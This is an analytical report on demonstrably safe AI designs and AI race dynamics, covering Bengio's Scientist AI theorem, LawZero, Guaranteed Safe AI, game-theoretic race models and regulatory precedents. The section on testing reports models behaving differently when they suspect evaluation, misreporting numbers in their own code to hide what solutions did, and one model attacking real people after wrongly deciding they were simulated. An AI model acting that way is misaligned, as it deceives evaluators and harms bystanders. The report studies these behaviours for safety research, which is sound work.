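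The predictor would still have to forecast the effects of its own answers. If a bank is fragile, publishing either "it will fail" or "it will survive" might make that prediction come true. Consequence-invariant training does not push the predictor toward either answer, so a separate program would choose between them by rules that people can inspect.

A company could break this requirement without changing its training code. If it trained ten predictors, released them all and kept the one that made the most money, it would be selecting predictors for their effects on the world. Companies routinely choose products this way, so an inspector would have to examine how the company chooses its predictors as well as how it trains them.

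The last part of the design is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were not. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm too much, the system gives no answer.

### What the theorem proves

Training starts from random settings and involves chance throughout, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. Their main theorem is

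chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*C* and *R* both depend on sorting predictors into bands whose members have about the same overall error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training multiplied that share by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The limit applies at every step of training, including to half-trained models, which could also do harm.

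The proof is short. By definition, the share of dangerous predictors in each band after training is at most *C* × *R*. The overall chance is a weighted average of those shares, so it can't exceed *C* × *R* either. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the argument that *C* and *R* are small, which is informal.

The argument about *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. If a predictor wrongly classified one style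 of manipulation as harmless, that single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors might have it.

The argument about *C* is that training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect *C* to be smaller than it would be for today's models, but not to expect any particular number. Training searches for extremely rare settings that predict well, and a network containing some goal-directed process might be among them. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a process could hold beliefs that never appear in the predictor's explanations, but reply that to cause harm it would have to keep giving wrong answers about safety, which training penalises.

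Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. The search is also difficult. Nearly all random predictors are very bad at predicting, so researchers would learn little by sampling them about the low-error bands where trained models end up. Scientist AI is therefore close to the hard case of a proof with an assumption that nobody can check, although experiments could count against the assumption.

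The guardrail judges one answer at a time, but a series of acceptable answers could add up to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that even a perfect copy of *P*<sub>n</sub> would be safe behind the guardrail, and someone would need to check that assumption for each use. The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities in *P*<sub>n</sub>, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the training data show no sign of.

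The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, larger agents built on the predictor, or interactions among several predictors. The definition of a safe design permits leaving out misuse but not honest mistakes, because a mistake can be catastrophic. Leaving out agents raises the hard case in which a short program turns the predictor into an agent, and the leading companies mostly sell agents.

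LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, acknowledges these limits and calls the argument a formal case that depends on assumptions. But on its home page, LawZero promises "strong safety guarantees" and an AI that eliminates the risks of misalignment, which is more than the theorem supports.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero has raised money quickly. It began with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. It then announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero said would help it train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

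The largest sum came in September 2026 from the Canadian and German governments. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money would pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount may be lower. Even the full amount is about 1% of Alexander's lowest estimate of what OpenAI would spend on training GPT-6.

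LawZero has not published a trained Scientist AI. Its research page lists two papers about the idea and an experiment on existing models. In the experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models as they processed one sentence in a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn to distinguish a kind of disturbance that developers have used in training from one that developers sometimes use when running a finished model. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is in training. The result is a useful warning about existing models, but it doesn't test any part of the argument for Scientist AI.

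A direct test will be expensive because Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. They do suggest retraining an existing model on the new kind of data as an experiment, to see whether it becomes more honest and reasons more accurately. A good result would be encouraging, but it would provide little evidence about *C* or *R* for a predictor that LawZero trained from scratch.

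LawZero also plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents, blocking actions it judges too dangerous. The first product may be this guardrail rather than a replacement for today's AI systems. The agent would remain as untrustworthy as before, so the safety of the pair would depend on how often the guardrail was right. A company could adopt the guardrail without giving up its own models, but the theorem doesn't cover this arrangement.

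### Guaranteed Safe AI

A different programme would check what an AI system does, whatever happened in its training. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Tegmark, described it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
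- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

For an AI system that controls the gates of a dam, the world model would describe the river, the rainfall and the gates, and the specification would require the water to stay below a certain height. The verifier would have to prove that the system will keep it there for every pattern of rainfall in the model, or at least that the chance of failure is tiny. Nobody would have to trust the system or understand how it works, because an outsider could check the proof.

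Engineers already use mathematical proofs to verify software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, assuming that the processor works as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of stealing data by exploiting how processors predict which instructions come next. The seL4 proof was still correct, but it did not cover leaks of this kind.

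Physical systems have many more such gaps than processors do. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the threats people fear most, such as an engineered virus, involve processes too complex to model accurately. Nobody can measure the starting state of a human body, let alone a society, well enough to prove what will happen to it. Writing proofs faster wouldn't help, because the difficulty is knowing whether their premises are true.

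Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a range of possibilities, and the verifier can check that an action is safe in all of them. Engineers treat uncertain loads on a bridge the same way. But the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the model of the dam allowed for every conceivable storm, the controller could pass the check only by keeping the reservoir nearly empty. If the model for a system that writes to millions of people included all their possible reactions, the verifier might not approve any message.

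Writing the specification is also hard. "Water below ten metres" is easy to state, but "no catastrophe" isn't, and a capable system might find a terrible outcome that still satisfies the words. Bengio and colleagues face the same problem when they ask designers to name a harm. They admit that a definition robust enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that Scientist AI can instead weigh several readings of an ordinary-language definition and withhold any answer that is dangerous under a plausible reading. That should help with ambiguity, but not with harms that nobody thought of.

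Scientist AI might supply the world model that Guaranteed Safe AI needs for matters that physics equations can't describe. The resulting proof would depend on whether that model was accurate, which in turn depends on assumptions that LawZero has yet to test.

### Why passing tests isn't enough

Without a proof, developers rely mainly on tests. AI models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently when they do, whereas a bridge behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching.

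Recognising a test may or may not change how a model behaves. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Evaluators would then measure only a tenth of its real failure rate, so a model that misbehaved half the time in real use would fail just 5% of its tests.

Some early evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a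 single task. If the result holds up, a conclusion drawn from Fable 5.1 about how models respond to tests was out of date by the next release.

The same model also cheated least on a larger set of tests that peralice was developing, about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best, Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought some of these cases were grading errors by the software, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid what its solutions really did.

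Anthropic checks its models' internal activity, as well as their writing, for awareness of being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of that activity linked the idea of being in a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly reports whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

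An incident in July 2026 suggests that bad results should not be discounted in the same way, even though a model may misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things.

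Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So a failed test is a much stronger reason to worry about a model than a passed test is to trust it.

Developers can also watch a model in real use, usually by having another AI system review its actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it is also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

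### How close present designs come

No existing design meets the definition. There is plenty of evidence about the safety of the most capable models, but most of it comes from tests and monitoring, and the developer controls much of what outsiders see. UK AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

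Guaranteed Safe AI comes closest to demonstrable safety where engineers understand the physical system and can state what they want, as with the dam. In such cases, a regulator or even a rival state could check the evidence. But governments are racing to build general AI systems, and nobody has a world model that covers everything such a system might do.

Scientist AI addresses loss of control at high levels of capability more directly. There is a serious argument for it, but no working system. Its best feature as a candidate is that outsiders can identify the argument's assumptions and try to refute them. They can't do this for an ordinary language model, because nobody can state what would have to be true for it to be safe.

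A design can be demonstrably safe without a complete proof. Regulators approve aircraft based on engineering arguments, tests and experience. LawZero could build up similar evidence by training a small Scientist AI from scratch, giving outside researchers full access, and inviting them to search for dangerous versions. It could then run the predictor as a guardrail on situations like the one in which Mythos 5 attacked real people, and repeat all this with larger models. If the assumptions held up in these tests, a sceptical official would have evidence that her own experts could check. By December 2026 LawZero had the money to begin, but it had not published results from the small model.

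## How a safe design would change the incentive to race

Even if LawZero or another group succeeds and officials everywhere accept the evidence, a state might choose not to use the safe design, because it could lose the race with a slower or less capable system.

### An invented race between two states

An invented example shows how the incentive to race depends on the size of that handicap. Two states compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses between a safe design and an unsafe one without seeing the other's choice. If both choose the same kind, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one builds unsafely, it wins with probability 0.5 + *g*, where *g* is the handicap from building safely. An unsafe winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which destroys the prize and makes each state lose 100.

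Two safe states can expect 50 each. Winning with an unsafe system is worth only 80 on average, because the winner gains 100 nine times in ten and loses 100 the tenth time. It also costs the loser an average of 10. The expected payoffs are therefore:

- for an unsafe state with a safe rival, (0.5 + *g*) × 80;
- for a safe state with an unsafe rival, (0.5 − *g*) × 100 − (0.5 + *g*) × 10;
- for each of two unsafe states, 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35.

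| Handicap *g* | Each state if both are safe | Unsafe state with a safe rival | Safe state with an unsafe rival | Each state if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 64 | 12 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 48 | 34 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 44 | 39.5 | 35 |

When the handicap is 0.3, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Building unsafely gives a state a higher payoff whether its rival is safe (64 against 50) or unsafe (35 against 12), so both build unsafely and get 35, although each would get 50 if both built safely. When the handicap is 0.05, building safely gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty or a law to make it build safely.

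When the handicap is between about 0.09 and 0.125, each state does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An agreement to build safely sustains itself because neither side gains by breaking it, but each has to trust that the other will comply. They don't need much trust. At a handicap of 0.1, a state does better by building safely if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

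So a safe design can end this race even if it carries a handicap, as long as the handicap is small compared with the danger of the alternative. Unlike in Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe matters here, because a state can reduce the chance of ruin by building safely. If a disaster meant a loss of 300 for each state, an agreement would hold even at a handicap of 0.3, because an unsafe state with a safe rival would get only 48.

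### A state that sees no danger

All this assumes that both states know about the 10% risk. Suppose one of them believes that its own system can't fail but its rival's might. Against a safe rival, it expects (0.5 + *g*) × 100 from building unsafely. If *g* is above zero, this is more than the 50 it expects from building safely. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 45 from building unsafely and 45 − 110*g* from building safely. It therefore races at any handicap above zero. Tegmark criticised supporters of a democratic coalition for this confidence.

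A safe design with a small handicap still helps when an overconfident state builds recklessly, because the other state has no reason to copy it. With a handicap of 0.05, the other state gets 39.5 by building safely and 35 by building recklessly. The chance of disaster is then 5.5%, compared with 10% if both were reckless. A penalty could change the overconfident state's choice without changing its beliefs.

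A trustworthy system might also change the beliefs that drive the race. One listener to Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast commented that people could ask a Scientist AI how likely a plan for controlling superintelligence was to end in doom. If it answered "88.5%", they might drop the plan. Another listener replied that many people wouldn't ask, and that others would go ahead anyway for fear of those who hadn't. A government would also have to trust the system over its own engineers, which seems unlikely if a foreign laboratory had trained it.

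### Whether a safe system could keep up

Nobody knows what *g* would be for a real safe design. Bengio thinks it could be zero or negative for Scientist AI. He told Wiblin that the design can reuse today's neural networks and much of their training data, with changes to how developers format the data and what they train the system to do. Scientist AI might also reason better than current models, because systems that learn cause and effect tend to handle unfamiliar situations better.

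Wiblin was sceptical and asked why companies weren't spending more on Scientist AI if it would be more capable. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were so focused on staying competitive that they worked only on small changes to the current recipe. A different recipe would take people and new code as well as money. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company could fall behind if it moved a fifth of its staff to a project that failed, but a company that was already losing might be glad to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, though neither of them had a particular company in mind.

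Bengio's explanation is believable, but it means the handicap includes the cost of switching. Even if the finished system were as good as any other, the first company to adopt it would pay for the experiments, and its rivals could wait for the results. Training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars. That is a good reason for governments to pay for the demonstration, as Canada and Germany have begun to do on a smaller scale.

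A more serious objection is that an AI that only gives advice can lose to one that acts, even if the adviser is more accurate. A listener imagined two armies with superintelligent AI. One has an "aimbot", which tells soldiers where to aim, and the other has a "killbot", which holds the gun and shoots. The killbot's army has the advantage even if the aimbot gives excellent advice. Similarly, a company with a brilliant adviser might lose to one staffed entirely by AI agents. If this is right, *g* could be large for a predictor that only answers questions, however accurate it is.

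Bengio replies that his predictor can become an agent. The predictor would estimate the probability that each possible action achieves the user's goal and stays safe, and the agent would use those estimates to choose its actions. He says he can extend the mathematics to give such an agent the same kind of guarantees. But the theorem Bengio and colleagues published in July covers only the predictor. The listener also doubted that a system trained only to predict could match one trained directly to act.

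The paper makes a more limited claim about performance than Bengio made in the interview. It argues that safety and accuracy support each other, because the constraints that make the predictor accurate also make coordinated deception difficult. But it says that competitive performance depends on separate premises about how well the predictor approximates its target and whether it learns the ordinary meaning of statements.

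LawZero plans to test part of this by training small models in the new way and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. A good result would be evidence that the new method makes models only slightly worse at answering questions. It would be much weaker evidence about agents, or about models thousands of times larger.

The handicap probably also depends on the task. An honest predictor could well be the better tool for finding drugs or forecasting floods, where a wrong answer does more harm than a short delay. In a cyberattack, a system that has to check each action may lose to one that doesn't. A safe design might therefore end the race among companies selling scientific tools long before it affected the race between armies, which is the one Vance and Hegseth worry about most.

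### Rivals who choose how much safety to buy

The invented game allows only two choices, but real developers can decide how much to spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning.

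If a developer spends *X* on safety and *Y* on performance, its performance is

*Q* = *B* × *Y*<sup>β</sup>

and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

*S* = *A* × *X*<sup>α</sup> / *Q*<sup>θ</sup>.

The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly more computing power improves the results. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. It can be negative if better systems are also safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low where customers insist on safety, as with self-driving cars.

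If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, *S* is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%, because the added performance undoes more safety than the added safety work provides. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%.

The effect of chip prices therefore depends on the safety cost, θ. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. When θ is lower, high prices leave developers with less computing power for making their systems safer. So a tax on everyone's chips that is sensible today could become a mistake once there is a safe design with a low safety cost.

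American export controls are different because they raise the price for one side only. In the model, a very large price advantage for one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, since its rival can no longer compete and the favored developer is free to be careful. A modest advantage can increase the danger unless θ is low. It is therefore hard to say how chip controls affect safety without knowing how large an advantage they create.

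The safety cost, θ, also affects whether a close race is dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that close rivals cut corners on safety when θ is high, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but stay safe when it is low. If a safe design kept θ low, it would matter much less that Chinese models are close behind American ones.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that wrongly thinks safety is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the error is large enough, subsidising the more cautious rival is safer than subsidising the overconfident developer. If the error is small, subsidising the cautious rival can backfire, partly because the overconfident developer cuts corners to keep up. They found these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove them in general. Nobody has good estimates of θ for advanced AI either, so whether a policy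 helps or harms in the model depends on what is assumed about the safety cost.

### Faster safety research and lower danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops can't start again. Their newer model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down while safety research catches up. Two firms can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed σ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time.

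The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Also suppose the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) is the same however far the firms get above the safe level. The outcome then depends on the hazard as follows.

| Speed of safety research (σ) | Permanent pacing is impossible | Both racing and pacing are possible | Permanent racing is not an equilibrium |
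|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hazard below 0.5 | hazard from 0.5 to 1 | hazard above 1 |
| 0.9 | hazard below 0.1 | hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 | hazard above 0.2 |

Racing adds 1 − σ to a firm's speed. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − σ) × (2 − 1), which is the lower limit. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − σ) × 2, which is the upper limit. Faster safety research raises σ and so lowers both limits, which means firms will slow down at levels of danger at which they would previously have raced.

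In the middle column, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has lost its advantage and is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make the leader race if it is sure its rival will.

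Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can see only the models its rival has released, the rival can work at full speed in private and build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR has done, could shorten the delay before rivals find out.

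Reducing the danger, by contrast, favours racing. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the hazard is 1.2, so the firms pace and nobody is at risk. Researchers then discover a technique that reduces the hazard by two-thirds, to 0.4. Pacing can no longer last. Once both firms race, a disaster comes after 2.5 units of time on average, even though every system above the safe level is less dangerous than before the discovery.

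A technique that removed the hazard completely would not have this effect, because the firms could race without risking a disaster. But if danger grows steadily as firms go further above the safe level, they may keep racing even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do, because they never get far enough ahead of it for the danger to deter them.

### Safer technology and more speed

People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, a pattern researchers call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how this could happen with AI. Suppose researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns the method. Several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before, because companies have used the extra safety to build more capable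 ones and outdo their rivals.

The explanation comes from a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, in which companies trade safety for performance. Companies may trade away all of a small safety improvement for higher performance. A large enough improvement does make them safer, because they reach a point where higher performance is prohibitively expensive. Reckless companies may already be at that point, in which case even a small improvement makes them safer. Fairly cautious companies are not, and a small improvement may encourage them to take risks they had been avoiding.

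Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about states. When competitors hold back from the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation".

In the invented race, making the unsafe design less dangerous can raise the chance of disaster. When the handicap is 0.08, both states build safely and there is no risk of disaster. If researchers then make the unsafe design half as dangerous, an unsafe winner causes a disaster only 5% of the time. A state with a safe rival would now get 52.2 by building unsafely and 50 by staying safe, so both states switch to the unsafe design. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 5%, and each state's expected payoff falls from 50 to 42.5.

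What safety researchers choose to improve affects the temptation to cut corners. Reducing the safe design's handicap weakens that temptation by making the design more attractive, but a patch that makes unsafe systems somewhat less dangerous can strengthen it. LawZero's plan to sell Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents is closer to a patch, unless the guardrail works almost perfectly.

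The invented game exaggerates this effect because the states have only two choices and switch abruptly between them. Modeling Cooperation says total risk could rise above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. Risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it.

In Gan's model of three labs, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original speed. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Catastrophe is still less likely than before, so risk compensation isn't a good reason to stop safety research.

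If labs speed up when their systems become safer, safety research can achieve less while the race continues. Gan estimates that requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, because the labs would go faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. These estimates depend on the same assumed starting point as his earlier ones, and Gan has no data on how real labs respond when their systems become safer.

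### A controllable prize

A safe design could also make states more eager to race. It would make winning more valuable and remove the fear of losing control of AI, which Tegmark expects to restrain them.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, includes a simple model of this choice. Two states can each build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A state that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *P*, building alone is worthwhile only if

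*P* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The limit is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the limit, the race is a stag hunt, so two states that trust each other can pause without any threat of punishment. The author finds this encouraging because Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

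But the same formula implies, worryingly, that a safe design could make the race much harder to stop. Suppose the design reduces *P* from 20% to 1%, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. Before the discovery, both states could agree to pause. Afterwards, each would rather build, regardless of what the other does, although the race would be much less likely to end in loss of control.

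Stopping the race might still be desirable even with a safe design. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state might attack a rival's superintelligence project before the rival could finish it, and that even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate enough power to destroy liberal democracy. Bengio also worries about extreme concentration of power, which he told Wiblin is probably now more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to avoid losing control unintentionally. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain such power may also become careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

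In the invented race, a larger prize makes the safe design harder to sustain, but only up to a point. If the prize rises to 200 and each state still loses 100 in a disaster, the handicap must be below about 0.07, down from 0.09, for building safely to be best whatever the rival does. An agreement can sustain itself only up to a handicap of about 0.09, down from 0.125. However large the prize, building safely remains best at handicaps below 0.05, because an unsafe winner still has a 10% chance of destroying what it has won.

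Governments could also try to reduce the advantage of winning the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as that advantage shrinks, and when states are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first state to build AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive advantage than supporters of racing think. It adds that governments can influence whether their rivals race. Bengio proposes a treaty in which countries promise to build advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. The last two promises would give each country less to fear from losing the race, which a safe design can't do by itself.

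### The doomed climber

The most radical objection is that safety work makes the eventual disaster worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall and will let her fall from higher up.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

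1. A safety failure is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make it likely that the first failure will come when AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't work on AI safety. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. For example, they accept that air travel is worth it, even though maintenance checklists may have led to bigger airplanes and therefore deadlier crashes.

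A safe design directly challenges the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could ever become good enough, for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety needs very precise control, while even a random use of great power can do damage. And if AI's power to protect people and its power to harm them grow together, chance will eventually make the power to harm greater, and the later this happens, the worse the result will be.

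These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will reduce the risk to zero. But safety work can still be worthwhile if it makes failure unlikely enough. How unlikely depends on what would happen without it. Cappelen and colleagues count any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people as a failure. Suppose that without safety work, a failure that kills 10,000 people is certain, and that with it, AI becomes powerful enough that a failure would kill all eight billion people. The second failure would kill 800,000 times as many people, so on deaths alone, safety work would have to reduce the chance of failure to below one in 800,000.

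This calculation assumes that no larger disaster would follow the smaller one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar problem using the example of a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city, when nobody can protect the town or the city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly right. They reply that, unlike the later attacks, a later AI catastrophe isn't certain, and an early accident might lead people to take precautions that prevent it.

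An early accident might prevent a later one, but only if it persuaded governments to stop developers. Unlike a climber who falls back to the ground, developers who have an accident still have their chips, their methods and their most capable models. If governments didn't stop them, they could carry on from where they were, and refusing to work on safety would have caused an early disaster without preventing the later one.

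The argument is more persuasive when applied to competition. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which will speed up progress towards dangerous systems. This is risk compensation by investors, and it can happen even if AI only appears to be safe. A design with evidence of safety only up to a certain level of capability could have the same effect if developers use it to reach that level and then keep going.

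## How a safe design would change what the law can demand

A law could bar developers from building systems more capable than their safety evidence covers. Nobody has strong evidence that today's most capable systems are safe, so the law would effectively ban them, and the race-to-the-bottom argument is strongest against bans. If a demonstrably safe design existed, developers could obey the same law and continue building capable systems.

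Besides making safety rules cheaper, a safe design would let officials know what they could reasonably require, and they could make permission depend on meeting that requirement. Victims of unsafe AI would find it easier to win in court, and companies that owned the safe design might lobby for regulation. Each of these has happened in other industries, with mixed results.

### Rules based on the best available technology

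Environmental regulators often base pollution limits on what the cleanest factories achieve. Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identifies the best treatment methods that an industry can afford and calculates how much pollution a factory would still discharge if it used them. That amount becomes the limit for the whole industry. Lawyers call this a best-available-technology standard. A factory may use other methods to meet the limit, but its owner can't argue that the limit is impossible to meet, because other factories already meet it.

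Officials could write a rule like this for AI today. Because the best methods in use are tests and monitoring, the rule would only require every developer to be as careful as the most careful one, whose own systems may not be safe. Once one laboratory had demonstrated a safe design, officials could hold everyone else to that standard.

Until then, officials depend on companies to tell them what is possible, and companies have a reason to say that very little is.

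### Whether the ozone treaty needed substitutes first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, which was easy because pump sprays were a cheap alternative.

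The other uses of CFCs were harder to cut. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and the National Academy of Sciences each estimated the largest cut in CFC use that the United States could make at any price. Rand put it at 25% and the Academy at 50%. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, describes these estimates in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that supporters of larger cuts could not rebut the industry because they lacked its technical knowledge.

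Eight years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out. Within a decade, production and use had fallen by more than 80%.

People still disagree about whether good substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty led to the substitutes. If the treaty came first, legislators may be able to regulate AI before a safe design exists, but otherwise they may have to wait for one.

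Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the treaty drove the development of substitutes for CFCs. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he told a Senate committee that the 1987 targets could not at first be met with the best available technologies. By making certain that the market for CFCs would shrink, the negotiators made research into alternatives profitable. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, gives more credit to the substitutes. He points out that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

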